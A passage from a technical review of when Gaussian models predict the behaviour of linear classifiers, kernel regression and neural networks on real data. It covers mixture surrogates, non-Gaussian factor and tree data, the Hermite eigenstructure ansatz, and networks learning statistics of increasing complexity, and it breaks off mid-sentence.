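They also point to a use for these results in classical learning theory. Many bounds on the test error rely on the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of predictors can fit coin-flip labels. Physicists know how to compute its value for Gaussian data, and if universality holds, that value would apply to real data too. But the Rademacher complexity depends on the number of mistakes, a non-convex loss, and Gerace and colleagues only conjecture universality for such losses.

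### Random teachers

When labels are random coin flips, there is nothing to learn. In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) instead let the label depend on a single projection u·x plus noise, where physicists call u the teacher. The features again come from a Gaussian mixture. They derive the training and test errors with the replica method and say that an existing proof for mixtures carries over to their case.

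The cluster means affect neither error if the teacher is unrelated to them. This requires u to be nearly perpendicular to every cluster mean. It must also remain nearly perpendicular after multiplication by the covariance matrices in the solution, because otherwise the penalty could tilt the fitted weights towards a mean. The loss and the labelling rule must have the same symmetry under sign changes as before, and the penalty must be a ridge. A random teacher satisfies the first condition almost automatically, since a random direction in 2,000 dimensions typically has a correlation of about 0.02 with any fixed direction.

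If the clusters also have equal covariances, both errors are the same as for one Gaussian. If there is also no ridge penalty and the minimizer is unique, that Gaussian can even have identity covariance. The largest number of examples per feature at which the classes are still separable is therefore the same as for Gaussian data. It is 2 for pure noise and grows without limit as the noise goes to zero.

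Pesce and colleagues tested these predictions on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and grey-scale CIFAR-10. They passed the images through 2,000 random nonlinear features, discarded the real labels and generated new ones with a random teacher. With almost no ridge penalty, the training and test errors matched those for Gaussian data with identity covariance, in both least squares and logistic regression. With larger penalties, they matched the prediction that used the measured covariance.

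When Pesce and colleagues replaced the random features of CIFAR-10 with wavelet features, structured random projections or the raw pixels, the training error of least squares still agreed perfectly with Gaussian theory, but the test error clearly deviated from it.

The training errors must again agree. With more examples than features and no ridge penalty, least squares fits the linear part of the labels exactly, so only the noise contributes, and the mean training error is σ²(1 − p/n) for any full-rank data. Agreement in test error isn't guaranteed, so it does test the Gaussian theory. For Gaussian features, the test error is σ²n/(n − p) whatever their covariance, so for n > p any mismatch must come from the shape of the distribution rather than a poor choice of covariance.

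Pesce and colleagues suspect unequal covariances between clusters, and they give an artificial example. Two clusters centred at zero contain 80% and 20% of the data. In the larger cluster, half of the directions have variance 0.1 and the other half have variance 1.9. In the smaller cluster, these variances are swapped. Applying the leave-one-out argument for ridge regression to each cluster separately, with n = 2p and no ridge, gives these values:

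| | Single Gaussian | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Typical qᵢ, larger cluster | 1 | 0.74 |
| Typical qᵢ, smaller cluster | 1 | 3.85 |
| Training error | 0.50 σ² | 0.50 σ² |
| Test error | 2.00 σ² | 2.37 σ² |

Examples in the smaller cluster vary mostly along directions that few other examples cover, so the model can easily change its predictions for them and fits more of their noise. As with vectors of unequal length, the qᵢ don't concentrate around a common value.

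These mismatches seem to conflict with Loureiro and colleagues' accurate predictions of the test error of ridge regression on wavelet features of MNIST. But both the datasets and the labels differ. When n exceeds p and there is no ridge, all the test error comes from noise, and this is the term that varying lengths or covariances inflate. With the odd and even labels of real digits, a linear model has much less to treat as noise than with labels from random teachers, so the real labels probably test this term less severely.

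### Teachers aligned with the clusters

Real labels describe the classes, so the teacher vector that represents them is not a random direction. Pesce and colleagues study this case using two clusters with means μ and −μ and identity covariance, and gradually rotate the teacher towards μ. They report that even a small alignment breaks Gaussian universality.

For ridge regression, this conclusion depends on which Gaussian one compares with. Let μ and u be the same vector of length one, with n = 1.2p, a ridge of δ = 0.7p and no noise. The formula of Pesce and colleagues gives a test error of 0.281 for the mixture. Their comparison, a Gaussian with identity covariance, gives 0.316. But the distance between the clusters adds variance along μ, so the total covariance of the mixture is I + μμᵀ, with variance 2 in that direction. For a single Gaussian with this covariance, κ is 1, the learnability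 is ⅔ along μ and ½ elsewhere, and the error formula gives

1.263 × (1 − ⅔)² × 2 = 0.281.

This is exactly the error for the mixture. A Gaussian surrogate, as used so far, has the full covariance of the data, including the variance between clusters, and in this example ridge regression has the same error on the surrogate as on the mixture.

Pesce and colleagues also prove that the alignment has no effect when there is no ridge penalty and n > p. Least squares then recovers the linear target up to noise, whatever the target's direction.

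Pesce and colleagues were puzzled that Gaussian predictions with real labels had worked in earlier studies, although those labels must be aligned with the clusters. They attribute this to how those studies constructed a teacher. Many linear rules can reproduce the labels of a limited number of examples in a very high-dimensional space, and the usual choice, the one with the smallest norm, aligns only weakly with the clusters. In their two-cluster model, the remaining discrepancy is small. For squared error, a simpler explanation is that Loureiro and colleagues used the full measured covariance, and their predictions don't depend on the choice of teacher.

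For other losses, a matching covariance isn't enough. Pesce and colleagues also saw a mismatch with aligned teachers in logistic regression, where the shape of the distribution along the label direction can matter as well as its covariance.

### A label that follows a gap in the data

Suppose that along one direction, the coordinate s of each example is +1 or −1 plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, and the label is the sign of s. The class boundary lies in the gap between the two groups. About 0.003% of points fall within 0.2 of the boundary, since a point must be at least four standard deviations from the centre of its group to get that close. A Gaussian variable with the same variance, 1.04, is within 0.2 of zero about 16% of the time.

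A slightly wrong classifier makes its mistakes on points near the boundary. Suppose training finds the direction of s but also puts some random weight on many other directions, so that the output is s + az, where z is a standard normal variable independent of s. The share of mistakes is then as follows.

| Size of the fluctuations, a | Two groups | Gaussian with the same variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02% | 6.2% |
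| 0.5 | 3.2% | 14.5% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 25% |

The Gaussian prediction is off by a factor of about 300 when the classifier is good and by a factor of 1.5 when it is poor, so the prediction can become less accurate as training improves the classifier.

The correlation between s and its label also drops, from 0.98 for the two groups to 0.80 when s is Gaussian and the label is its sign. The usual surrogate keeps the correlation at 0.98 by using continuous labels, but a single Gaussian can't reproduce both this correlation and two-valued labels.

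A mixture of two Gaussians solves the problem in this example because each group is Gaussian. In *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*, Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023) prove that replacing data with a Gaussian mixture works much more generally. They replace each example with a draw from a Gaussian that has the mean and covariance of the example's class. They assume that within each class, w·x is nearly Gaussian for every weight vector w that the fit could produce. This is Saeed and Montanari's condition applied to each class separately, and the proof also builds on theirs.

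The theorem allows the label to be any function of the class. Earlier results required the label to depend on a few projections of the features, which is unnatural for a label such as "coat". The theorem also applies to several models fitted to the same data, such as the members of an ensemble, and shows that their joint behaviour is the same on the surrogate as on that data.

To test it, Dandi and colleagues trained a generator on Fashion-MNIST to produce images of a chosen class. They passed these images through 1,176 random features, then used ridge and logistic regression to separate odd-numbered from even-numbered classes. For both methods, the training and test errors matched those on a mixture of ten Gaussians. But the generator makes its images by transforming Gaussian noise, so real photographs might behave differently.

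### When a class is not Gaussian

The assumption of Dandi and colleagues depends on the fitted weights, so one can't check it from the data distribution alone. Mai and Liao (2024) make this criticism in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* and give a condition on the data itself.

In their model, each example is a linear combination of p independent factors. The k-th factor equals ysₖ + eₖ, where y = ±1 is the class, sₖ is the signal strength and eₖ is symmetric noise with variance 1. A few factors are informative, meaning that their average depends on the class, and the rest have sₖ = 0. If every eₖ is Gaussian, the data are a mixture of two Gaussians.

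For smooth convex losses with a ridge penalty, Mai and Liao show that the output on a new example behaves like

ym + Σₖ ψₖeₖ + σ₀z,

where the sum runs over the informative factors, z is a standard normal variable, and m, ψₖ and σ₀ solve a set of equations. This has the same form as the output formula of Yaakoubi and colleagues. The uninformative factors enter only through z, so their distributions don't matter, while the noise in an informative factor keeps its own distribution. Mai and Liao conclude that the share of mistakes matches the Gaussian mixture exactly when the noise in all informative factors is Gaussian.

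Consider a single informative factor with signal √2 and an output equal to this factor plus az. If the noise in the factor is Gaussian and a = 0.2, the classifier makes mistakes on 8.3% of new examples. If the noise is instead a coin flip of ±1, the factor is 2.41 or 0.41 in one class and −2.41 or −0.41 in the other. The classifier then makes mistakes on only 1.0% of new examples, although the class means and covariances are the same as with Gaussian noise. With a = 1, the coin-flip data give more mistakes than the Gaussian mixture, 17.4% compared with 15.9%. The mixture surrogate can therefore overestimate or underestimate the error on the same data, depending on how much the classifier fluctuates.

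These data satisfy the condition on quadratic forms that makes ridge regression universal, so the failure has a different cause from the one seen with vectors of unequal length. The squared loss also behaves differently here. Classifiers trained with it on the factor data and on the Gaussian mixture have the same error rate when tested on the factor data. But that rate differs from the one the mixture predicts, because the test examples aren't Gaussian.

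A classifier trained with the squared loss can't exploit non-Gaussian structure. For two Gaussian clusters of equal covariance, the squared loss with the best ridge penalty is known to be optimal. Mai and Liao trained classifiers on 800 samples with 200 features and two informative factors, and confirmed that the logistic loss did no better on Gaussian data. When the noise in one informative factor took one of two values with equal probability, the logistic loss gave higher accuracy than the squared loss, with the best ridge penalty for each.

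The same pattern appears in Fashion-MNIST with 512 training images. For coats and sandals, the histograms of the first two principal components are strongly lopsided, and accuracy on the real images differed from accuracy on the matching Gaussian mixture for all three losses tested. With the squared loss, training on the mixture gave about the same accuracy on real images as training on real images did, but with the logistic or squared hinge loss it did not. The squared loss was also less accurate than the other two. For dresses and sneakers, whose histograms are close to bell curves, the real and Gaussian accuracies matched much better, and the choice of loss made little difference.

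Two pairs of classes are too few to show how common either case is, and real images don't come from independent factors. Still, histograms along a few leading directions, which one can draw before training anything, correctly indicated which pair the Gaussian mixture would fail on.

### Data from a tree

In the factor model, one chooses the non-Gaussian noise. *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello, 2026) studies data in which the noise arises from a hierarchy. The motivating examples are language and images, where a few hidden variables at the top influence everything below.

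The model is a binary tree whose root is the label, with value +1 or −1. Each of the root's two children copies its value with probability 1 − ε and flips it with probability ε. Each child passes its value on to two children in the same way. After ℓ generations the tree has p = 2^ℓ leaves, which are the features.

By symmetry, the best linear classifier gives every leaf the same weight, so it takes a majority vote. Even with thousands of leaves, their sum is not Gaussian within each class, because a change near the top of the tree affects a large fraction of the leaves at once. If exactly one of the root's children takes the wrong value, the two halves of the tree tend to vote for opposite classes, and the majority is wrong half the time. This happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε) and contributes ε(1 − ε) to the error. If both children are wrong, which has probability ε², the vote is usually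 wrong. An exact calculation by Garnier-Brun and colleagues shows that the error is at least ε, however many leaves there are.

For a deep tree, the variance of the sum within a class, divided by its squared mean, is

γ = (1 − θ²)/(2θ² − 1), with θ = 1 − 2ε.

For ε = 0.01, γ is 0.043, so the mean is 4.8 standard deviations from zero. The vote is wrong for at least one tree in a hundred, but if the sum were Gaussian, it would be wrong for fewer than one in a million. Because this calculation uses the mean and variance within each class, a mixture with one Gaussian per class gives the same wrong error rate as a single Gaussian. The Gaussian prediction of the error is far too low here, whereas it was too high for the two groups with a gap.

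The discrepancy shrinks as ε grows. Above ε ≈ 0.146, the leaves of an infinitely deep tree contain no information about the root. Close to this threshold, the distribution of the sum approaches a Gaussian. At intermediate values of ε, the distribution is visibly non-Gaussian, but the Gaussian prediction for the probability that the sum has the wrong sign is already nearly right. An accurate prediction of the error rate therefore doesn't show that the outputs are Gaussian.

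To predict the error of a trained classifier, Garnier-Brun and colleagues split its weights into a part along the majority vote and a part perpendicular to it. The output, multiplied by the label, is then

m̄c + ξ,

where c is the rescaled sum of the leaves and ξ comes from the perpendicular weights. Their hybrid theory keeps the exact distribution of c, which they compute one generation at a time, and treats ξ as an independent Gaussian variable of variance q. The replica method gives equations for m̄ and q, and the share of mistakes is the average of Φ(−m̄c/√q) over c, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The idea is the same as in the conditional Gaussian equivalent for random features.

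Simulations of logistic regression on trees with 64 to 16,384 leaves agreed very well with the hybrid theory. The fully Gaussian version agreed with the hybrid theory near the threshold but underestimated the error by orders of magnitude for small ε. The equations also had to use a finite tree depth, because even a tree with thousands of leaves has only a dozen or so generations, and corrections that depend on depth fade slowly near the threshold.

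The theory also predicts a learning curve with two well-separated drops. For ε between about 0.080 and 0.146, the error first falls when n is of order p^ω, with

ω = 1 − 2 log₂(2θ²).

For ε = 0.12, ω is about 0.58. With 65,536 leaves, the more precise formula predicts this first drop at around 1,300 examples, far fewer than the number of features. If the ridge is small, the error rises again when n is comparable to p, as the model begins to fit random variation in the other directions. It then falls a second time. Below ε ≈ 0.080, a fixed number of examples is enough to do better than chance at any depth. In simulations, the hybrid theory stayed accurate down to about one example per 10,000 leaves.

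Garnier-Brun and colleagues haven't proved that ξ becomes Gaussian, and no existing theorem directly covers their data. Their method also requires knowing in advance which direction is non-Gaussian. Symmetry identifies that direction on the tree, but for photographs one would have to find such directions from the data, and there may be more than one.

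## Treating the raw inputs as Gaussian

Karkada and colleagues treat the pixels as jointly Gaussian and calculate a kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions from the pixel covariance, instead of measuring them on a pool of images.

### Eigenvalues from the pixel covariance

Let γ₁, γ₂, … be the variances of the images along their principal components, and let zᵢ be the i-th coordinate, rescaled to variance one. The method covers rotation-invariant kernels, which depend only on the lengths of x and x′ and on their inner product. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are of this kind, as are the neural tangent kernels of fully connected networks. If all images had the same length r, such a kernel would be a power series in the inner product,

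K(x, x′) = Σ_ℓ (c_ℓ/ℓ!) (x·x′)^ℓ.

Karkada and colleagues set r² equal to the total variance of the images and use the resulting c_ℓ. For the Gaussian kernel of width σ, c_ℓ is e^(−r²/σ²)/σ^(2ℓ).

Their Hermite eigenstructure ansatz assigns one eigenfunction and one eigenvalue to every list of whole numbers α₁, α₂, … that add up to ℓ:

φ = He_{α₁}(z₁) · He_{α₂}(z₂) ⋯ and λ = c_ℓ · γ₁^{α₁} · γ₂^{α₂} ⋯

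The eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials and are the same for every rotation-invariant kernel. The kernel affects only the numbers c_ℓ. The usual error formulas then give the learning curve from the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients.

For example, suppose two uncorrelated pixels have variances 0.5 and 0.1, and the kernel is Gaussian with σ² = 4. The linear terms have eigenvalues 0.5/4 = 0.125 and 0.1/4 = 0.025 relative to that of the constant function, and the square of the first pixel has (0.5/4)² ≈ 0.0156. Kernel regression needs fewer examples to learn directions with larger eigenvalues, so it learns both linear terms before the square. If the second variance is 0.05 instead, its linear term has eigenvalue 0.0125, and the ansatz predicts that the square is learned before it. *Rundown of "Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from only Raw Data Statistics"*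 (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a sixth power can be learned before a linear term if c₆γᵢ⁶ is larger than c₁γⱼ.

### Why Hermite polynomials

The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single pixel x with variance γ. The Gaussian kernel then corresponds to the features

e^(−x²/2σ²) · (1, x/σ, x²/(√2 σ²), …).

If the kernel is much wider than the data, the factor in front is close to 1 and each feature is much smaller than the one before it, so the principal directions can be found in order. The first is the constant, with eigenvalue about 1, and the second is x, with eigenvalue γ/σ². The feature x² has mean γ, so it overlaps with the constant. Subtracting this overlap leaves x² − γ, a multiple of He₂(z). For Gaussian x, x² − γ has variance 2γ², so the eigenvalue is 2γ²/(2σ⁴) = γ²/σ⁴, as in the ansatz. Subtracting from each function its overlap with the earlier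 ones is the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which produces the Hermite polynomials for Gaussian data. The neglected terms have relative size of about γ/σ².

The Gaussian assumption enters through the variance of x². For a symmetric distribution in which z⁴ has mean m, the variance of x² − γ is (m − 1)γ², so the eigenvalue is (m − 1)/2 times the ansatz value. A Gaussian has m = 3, so the factor is 1. For a pixel spread uniformly over an interval, m is 1.8 and the factor is 0.4. For a pixel that is either black or white with equal probability, m is 1 and the factor is zero. This effect would be visible in a measured kernel matrix but is not visible in the pixel covariance.

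Karkada and colleagues prove the ansatz for Gaussian inputs in two limits. One theorem covers the Gaussian kernel as its width goes to infinity. Its proof starts from the exact eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, which follow from Mehler's 1866 formula. The other theorem covers any kernel that depends only on x·x′ and has c_{ℓ+1} ≤ εc_ℓ for every ℓ. The error of the ansatz shrinks to zero in proportion to ε. In both limits the kernel approaches a constant, but the ratios between the smaller eigenvalues still determine what the model learns first.

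Mehler's formula also shows how accurate the ansatz is at a finite width. For one Gaussian coordinate, each further power multiplies the exact eigenvalue by t, where t/(1 − t)² = γ/σ². The ansatz multiplies by γ/σ² instead. The example with σ² = 4 gives the following values.

| Function | Ansatz | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel, variance 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.101 |
| Second pixel, variance 0.1 | 0.0250 | 0.0238 |
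| Square of the first pixel | 0.0156 | 0.0102 |
| Second pixel, variance 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0122 |

With a second variance of 0.05, the linear term still has a slightly larger exact eigenvalue than the square, and the order changes only when that variance falls below about 0.042. A wider kernel would make the ansatz more accurate, but it would also move the square later in the order, since the square comes first only if γ₁²/σ² exceeds γ₂. Photographs have thousands of directions with very unequal variances, so squares of strong directions can come before linear functions of weak ones even when the kernel is wide enough for the ansatz to be accurate.

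### Gaussian inputs with power-law variances

Other theorists have studied the same eigenvalues without requiring the c_ℓ to fall quickly. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) proves that, for Gaussian inputs and kernels that are polynomials in x·x′, each eigenvalue lies between two constant multiples of γ₁^{α₁} · γ₂^{α₂} ⋯, and the constants don't depend on the input dimension d. These bounds determine how fast the eigenvalues fall but not their exact values. Rizzi and colleagues show that the ratio of the true eigenvalue to the ansatz value tends to 1 as the effective dimension of the inputs grows without limit. They also prove that the error formulas hold for these kernels when the input variances follow a power law. Earlier proofs had verified the necessary conditions only for inputs with equal variance in all directions.

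The eigenfunctions are harder. Wortsman and Loureiro note that the Hermite polynomials are not the exact eigenfunctions of these kernels, and they switch to a kernel built from Hermite polynomials for their learning curves. Karkada and colleagues argue that the ansatz justifies this switch because it implies that the two kernels have nearly the same eigenvalues and eigenfunctions. Rizzi and colleagues conjecture a weaker version, that for every threshold u, the share of the target's variance in directions with eigenvalues below u is asymptotically the same for the true eigenfunctions and for the Hermite polynomials. The error formulas need only this share. Numerical experiments support the conjecture, but there is no proof.

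Wortsman and Loureiro find that when the variances are unequal, with γᵢ falling as i^(−a) for a below 1, kernel regression needs about d^(2(1−a)) examples to learn He₂(z₁), a quadratic function of the strongest direction. With equal variances it would need about d². For a = 0.5, this means on the order of d examples instead of d². A quadratic function of the weakest direction takes no fewer examples than it would with equal variances. In their simulations with d = 100 and a = 0.9, the error for a cubic function of the strongest direction approached zero over a range of n in which the error for equal variances levelled off.

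Rizzi and colleagues add that the double-descent peak caused by label noise can occur at a different n from the one at which the model learns the target. With equal variances, all quadratic functions have nearly the same eigenvalue, so κ falls below them all at once when n is of order d². The model then learns the quadratic part of the target, and the noise peak occurs at the same n. Unequal variances spread these eigenvalues out. With a = 0.25, a target concentrated in the strong directions becomes learnable when n is of order d^1.5, but most quadratic functions still have eigenvalues below κ, so the noise peak stays near d². As a approaches 1, the peaks flatten. For a above 1 and no ridge, the noise adds a constant proportional to a − 1 to the test error, however large n is.

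### Tests on photographs

Karkada and colleagues first compared the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions with those of measured kernel matrices. Eigenfunctions with nearly equal eigenvalues can mix freely, so comparing them one by one would be misleading. Instead, the researchers grouped the eigenfunctions by eigenvalue and measured how much each predicted group overlapped with each measured one. For the three combinations below, the measured eigenvalues were close to the predicted ones, and the predicted groups overlapped mostly with the matching measured groups.

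| Kernel | Images | Preprocessing | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 6 | CIFAR-5m | none | 9 |
| Laplace, σ = 11.3 | SVHN | partial whitening, unit length | 21 |
| Neural tangent kernel | ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | partial whitening, unit length | 40 |

Partial whitening shrinks the largest variances and leaves the small ones nearly unchanged, which spreads the variance over more directions. A second step rescales every image to length one. Both steps bring the images closer to being uniformly distributed on a sphere, where the expansion in powers of x·x′ is most accurate. In these cases, the theory predicts regression on the altered images, not on the original pixels.

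Karkada and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel on unprocessed CIFAR-5m images to predict learning curves for five tasks with real labels, including deer against horses, cars against ships, and dogs against all other classes. The measured errors followed the predictions for training sets of about ten to ten thousand images. Their tasks on SVHN included even against odd digits and prime against composite ones. For the learning curves, they used a ridge of 0.001 and compared the predictions with errors averaged over up to 50 training sets.

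They also replaced the labels with single Hermite polynomials of the image coordinates and compared the predicted and measured numbers of images the model needs to reduce its error to half the target's variance. For the Laplace kernel on ImageNet, the two agreed for polynomials of degree one to four. This comparison tests constant factors as well as rates, and it tests the eigenvalues more cleanly than a task with real labels because the target is known exactly.

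### Measuring the target's coefficients

Real labels also require measuring the target's coefficients. If the images were Gaussian, each polynomial's coefficient would be the average of the label times the polynomial. On real images the polynomials are correlated, so these averages count part of the target's variance more than once. A simple method that fits one polynomial at a time and subtracts it from the labels had the same problem, and the predicted curves for real labels were often very inaccurate.

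Karkada and colleagues solve this by running the Gram–Schmidt procedure on the real images. They evaluate 30,000 polynomials of the pixels on 80,000 images, remove the overlaps between polynomials in order of increasing degree, and then measure the coefficients. These overlaps are higher moments of the images, which the covariance does not determine. The model behind the successful predictions for real labels is therefore only partly Gaussian. Its eigenvalues depend only on the covariance, but the functions used to expand the target are fitted to the real images. Artificial targets spread over many polynomials didn't need this correction because the simpler method's errors averaged out.

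Gram–Schmidt on 30,000 polynomials doesn't take much less computation than diagonalizing a kernel matrix, and measuring the coefficients takes 80,000 labels, far more than the training sets contain. But the coefficients don't depend on the kernel, so the same measurement works for every rotation-invariant kernel and every width. The predictions also avoid the errors that come from using a finite pool. Karkada and colleagues diagonalized a kernel matrix of size 25,000 and saw these errors grow as n approached that size.

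### Where the ansatz breaks down

The ansatz can fail when the kernel is too narrow. The Gram–Schmidt argument requires each power of x to matter much less than the one before, so c_{ℓ+1}γ₁ must be much smaller than c_ℓ. For the Gaussian kernel, this means σ² must be much larger than γ₁. At γ₁/σ² = 0.5, the ansatz gives the sixth power of the first coordinate a relative eigenvalue of 0.0156, but the exact value is 0.0004, about 42 times smaller. If γ₁ is larger than σ², the predicted eigenvalues grow with the degree. In an experiment on synthetic Gaussian data with γ₁ ≈ 0.83, the agreement was clear for wide kernels but disappeared once σ fell to about 1. Because these data were exactly Gaussian, the kernel alone can cause a mismatch, including on real images.

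When the effective dimension is low, the ansatz is less accurate for kernels with a kink, such as the Laplace kernel, which has one at x = x′. The ansatz uses only the kernel's values on a sphere, but the lengths of real inputs vary, and they vary more when the effective dimension is low. Karkada and colleagues found that an effective dimension of about 20 was usually enough for the Laplace kernel, although the squared length of a Gaussian vector then has a standard deviation of 32% of its mean. The Gaussian kernel is smooth everywhere, and lowering the effective dimension hardly affected its agreement with the ansatz.

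The Laplace kernel's power series diverges for inputs outside the sphere, where about half of a Gaussian distribution lies. The coefficients c_ℓ eventually grow faster than any power, so as the degree increases, the largest predicted eigenvalue of each degree first falls and then rises without limit. The rise begins at a degree of roughly r²/γ₁, the total variance divided by the largest variance. Karkada and colleagues therefore stop the series at a degree between 5 and 10 and add the kernel's remaining variance to the ridge. With real labels, the predictions for the Laplace kernel matched experiment only after the researchers rescaled the images to unit length.

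The remaining cause is data that are too far from Gaussian. With a Gaussian kernel of width 3 and 8,000 examples from each dataset, the ansatz worked well for CIFAR-10, less well for SVHN, worse for MNIST and worst for Mushrooms, a table of categorical attributes such as cap shape and odour. The histograms along the first four principal components become less bell-shaped in the same order. Even for Mushrooms, the measured eigenvalues roughly followed the predicted trend, though the values were wrong. Karkada and colleagues leave it to future work to find a precise measure of when a dataset is "Gaussian enough".

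MNIST fits the weaker claim about features but not this theory. The error formulas accurately predicted learning curves on these digits when they used measured kernel eigenvalues, but eigenvalues calculated from the pixel covariance are wrong. The formulas' success on a dataset is therefore not evidence that its pixels can be treated as Gaussian.

### An idealized sphere in place of the data

One can even ignore the covariance. Lavie and Ringel (2024), in *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data*, compute the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions on an idealized distribution q that has all the kernel's symmetries. For a fully connected network, q can be the uniform distribution on a sphere, where the eigenfunctions are well-known polynomials. Lavie and Ringel then ask how many real examples the model needs to learn one of these eigenfunctions.

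Suppose the target is the eigenfunction φ, scaled to mean square one under q, with eigenvalue λ. Lavie and Ringel prove that recovering a fraction 1 − ε of it requires at least

n ≥ (1 − ε) · δ / (λ · √(E_D[φ²] · E_D[φ²])) = (1 − ε) · δ / (λ · E_D[φ²])

examples, where δ is the ridge and E_D[φ²] is the mean square of φ on the training set. The real data enter only through this last number. The theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the data, except that every training example must be a possible draw from q. In exchange, it gives only a lower limit on n. It also measures the recovered fraction by averaging over q instead of over real images, so a model could predict well on real images and still score badly, or the reverse.

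To test the bound, they reduced CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and MNIST to 18 principal components, which keep about 80% of the variance, and scaled every image to length one. The targets were random polynomials of degree one, two and four. In most cases the bound estimated well how many images it took for learning to begin, and the three targets kept the same order on every dataset. When they also whitened the images fully, so that all 18 directions had equal variance, scores under q closely approximated scores on real images.

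The bound can estimate when learning starts, but it can't give the rest of the curve, because it grows linearly with n and soon exceeds the maximum possible score.

An idealized distribution can also stand in for data that is not plausibly Gaussian, such as text. Lavie and Ringel consider a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learns in the fixed-kernel regime to copy the preceding token (a word or word fragment). They compute the eigenvalue for random sequences of tokens and conclude that, on any text, the number of examples needed to learn the task must grow at least in proportion to the context length times the vocabulary size. They haven't tested this bound on a trained language model.

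### The order in which networks learn polynomials

In a fixed-kernel model, the eigenvalues determine what the model learns first as n grows. Karkada and colleagues asked whether the same eigenvalues predict what an ordinary network learns first during training. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, each to fit a single Hermite polynomial, and counted the steps until the error fell below a tenth of the target's variance. Every step used new examples, with either Gaussian vectors or CIFAR-5m images as inputs. On Gaussian inputs, they confirmed that the first layer's weights had turned towards the directions in the target, so these networks did learn features.

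On both kinds of input, the time to learn a polynomial was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), where λ is its eigenvalue from the ansatz. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about ten times as long. When the researchers rescaled the network's output so that its features barely changed during training, the exponent was −1, as kernel theory predicts, and the same polynomial would take 100 times as long. Feature learning therefore kept the order in which the network learned the polynomials but reduced the ratios between their training times. On Gaussian inputs, the exponent stayed at −1/2 when the researchers varied the depth, width, learning rate, batch size and input variances, but they don't yet know why it has this value.

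Each of these networks learned a single artificial polynomial. A network that learns a real labelling rule has to fit many polynomials at once and may combine them in ways that these experiments can't reveal. An earlier paper, *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), used standard classification tasks and reported that networks first learn an essentially linear classifier and only later more complex functions. It didn't establish why this happens or how complexity should be measured.

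The kernel eigenvalues suggest one such measure, which depends on both direction and degree. A quadratic function of a strong direction can have a larger eigenvalue than a linear function of a weak one, but within any one direction, lower-degree functions have larger eigenvalues if the kernel is wide. Fitting functions of different degrees uses different statistics of the data. Suppose two equally common classes have labels +1 and −1. The average of the label times a pixel value is then half the difference between the class means. The average of the label times a product of two pixel values is half the difference between the classes' second moments, which depend on their means and covariances. A learner that fits linear functions first and quadratic ones next therefore uses the class means before the covariances, and both before any higher-order statistics.

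### Gaussian clones of image datasets

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, tested this order with artificial copies, or clones, of CIFAR-10. In one clone, each class is a Gaussian cloud with the correct mean but equal variance in all directions. In another, each cloud also has the correct covariance, as in the Gaussian mixtures used to study linear classifiers. A third consists of images from a generative adversarial network, which also reproduce some higher-order statistics. Samples from the Gaussian clones look like coloured noise or blurred patches, with no recognizable objects.

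They trained the same network on each clone and on the real photographs, and measured its error on real photographs throughout training. Early on, the error curves were nearly the same, so at that stage the network learned little from real photographs that it couldn't have learned from the class means. The network trained on the clone with means alone fell behind first, and the one trained on means and covariances fell behind later. The same order appeared in several convolutional networks and vision transformers, including networks pretrained on ImageNet.

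Belrose and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones. The artificial images matched the low-order statistics of each class and were otherwise as random as possible. Early in training, the networks classified these images well. Later they lost this ability while continuing to improve on real images.

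Two networks can have the same error on real photographs for different reasons, so matching curves alone don't prove that a network trained on photographs relies on means and covariances. In the second design, the network succeeds on images that contain no other information about the class, which shows that these statistics are enough for it at that stage. Belrose and colleagues also altered real images of one class so that their mean and covariance matched those of another class. Early in training, networks classified the altered images as members of the other class, even though the changes left much of the original image intact.

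They found a similar order in language models, where how often each token occurs corresponds to the class mean, and how often pairs of tokens occur together corresponds to the covariance. Early in training, the models got better at predicting random text that matched these frequencies, and later they got worse.

The Gaussian description of a trained network therefore stops working while the error on real images is still falling. From then on, the network uses edges, shapes and other structure that Gaussian data lacks, and it can get worse on the clones as it improves on photographs. Kernel regression at a fixed n has no such point in training time, but its polynomials of degree three and higher also respond to higher-order statistics of the classes. The predictions of Karkada and colleagues include those statistics through the measured coefficients of the target, so the theory can treat the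 pixels as Gaussian without treating each class as Gaussian. The clones have no such coefficients, and they lose any information about the labels that isn't in the class means and covariances.

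## Why real data might meet the conditions

No one has proved that CIFAR-10, or any other collection of photographs, satisfies the conditions of the universality theorems. Karkada and colleagues describe their phrase "Gaussian enough" as "nonrigorous and ill-defined" and invite statisticians to make it precise. A proof would have to bound the error from each of the six assumptions behind their predictions, which range from Gaussian pixels to a sufficiently large n. They expect the hardest part to be finding something provable to say about real images. In their 2026 paper on a theory of deep learning, Simon and colleagues ask more generally which few statistics of natural data determine what a model learns, and whether these differ between models and between stages of training.

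Any definition of "Gaussian enough" has to refer to a particular learning method, because no single measure of distance from a Gaussian predicts whether the Gaussian formula holds. Independent coin flips look nothing like a bell curve, but ridge regression on them follows the formula. The formula is wrong for the vectors r·g of unequal length, even though their histograms are smooth and single-peaked in every direction.

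There are several possible reasons why photographs nevertheless behave so well, and more than one of them may be right.

### Images as smooth functions of noise

An image generator turns a vector z of independent standard normal numbers into a picture x = Φ(z). Suppose Φ never stretches distances by more than a factor L. By a classical theorem, every measurement f(x) that changes no faster than the distance moved then satisfies

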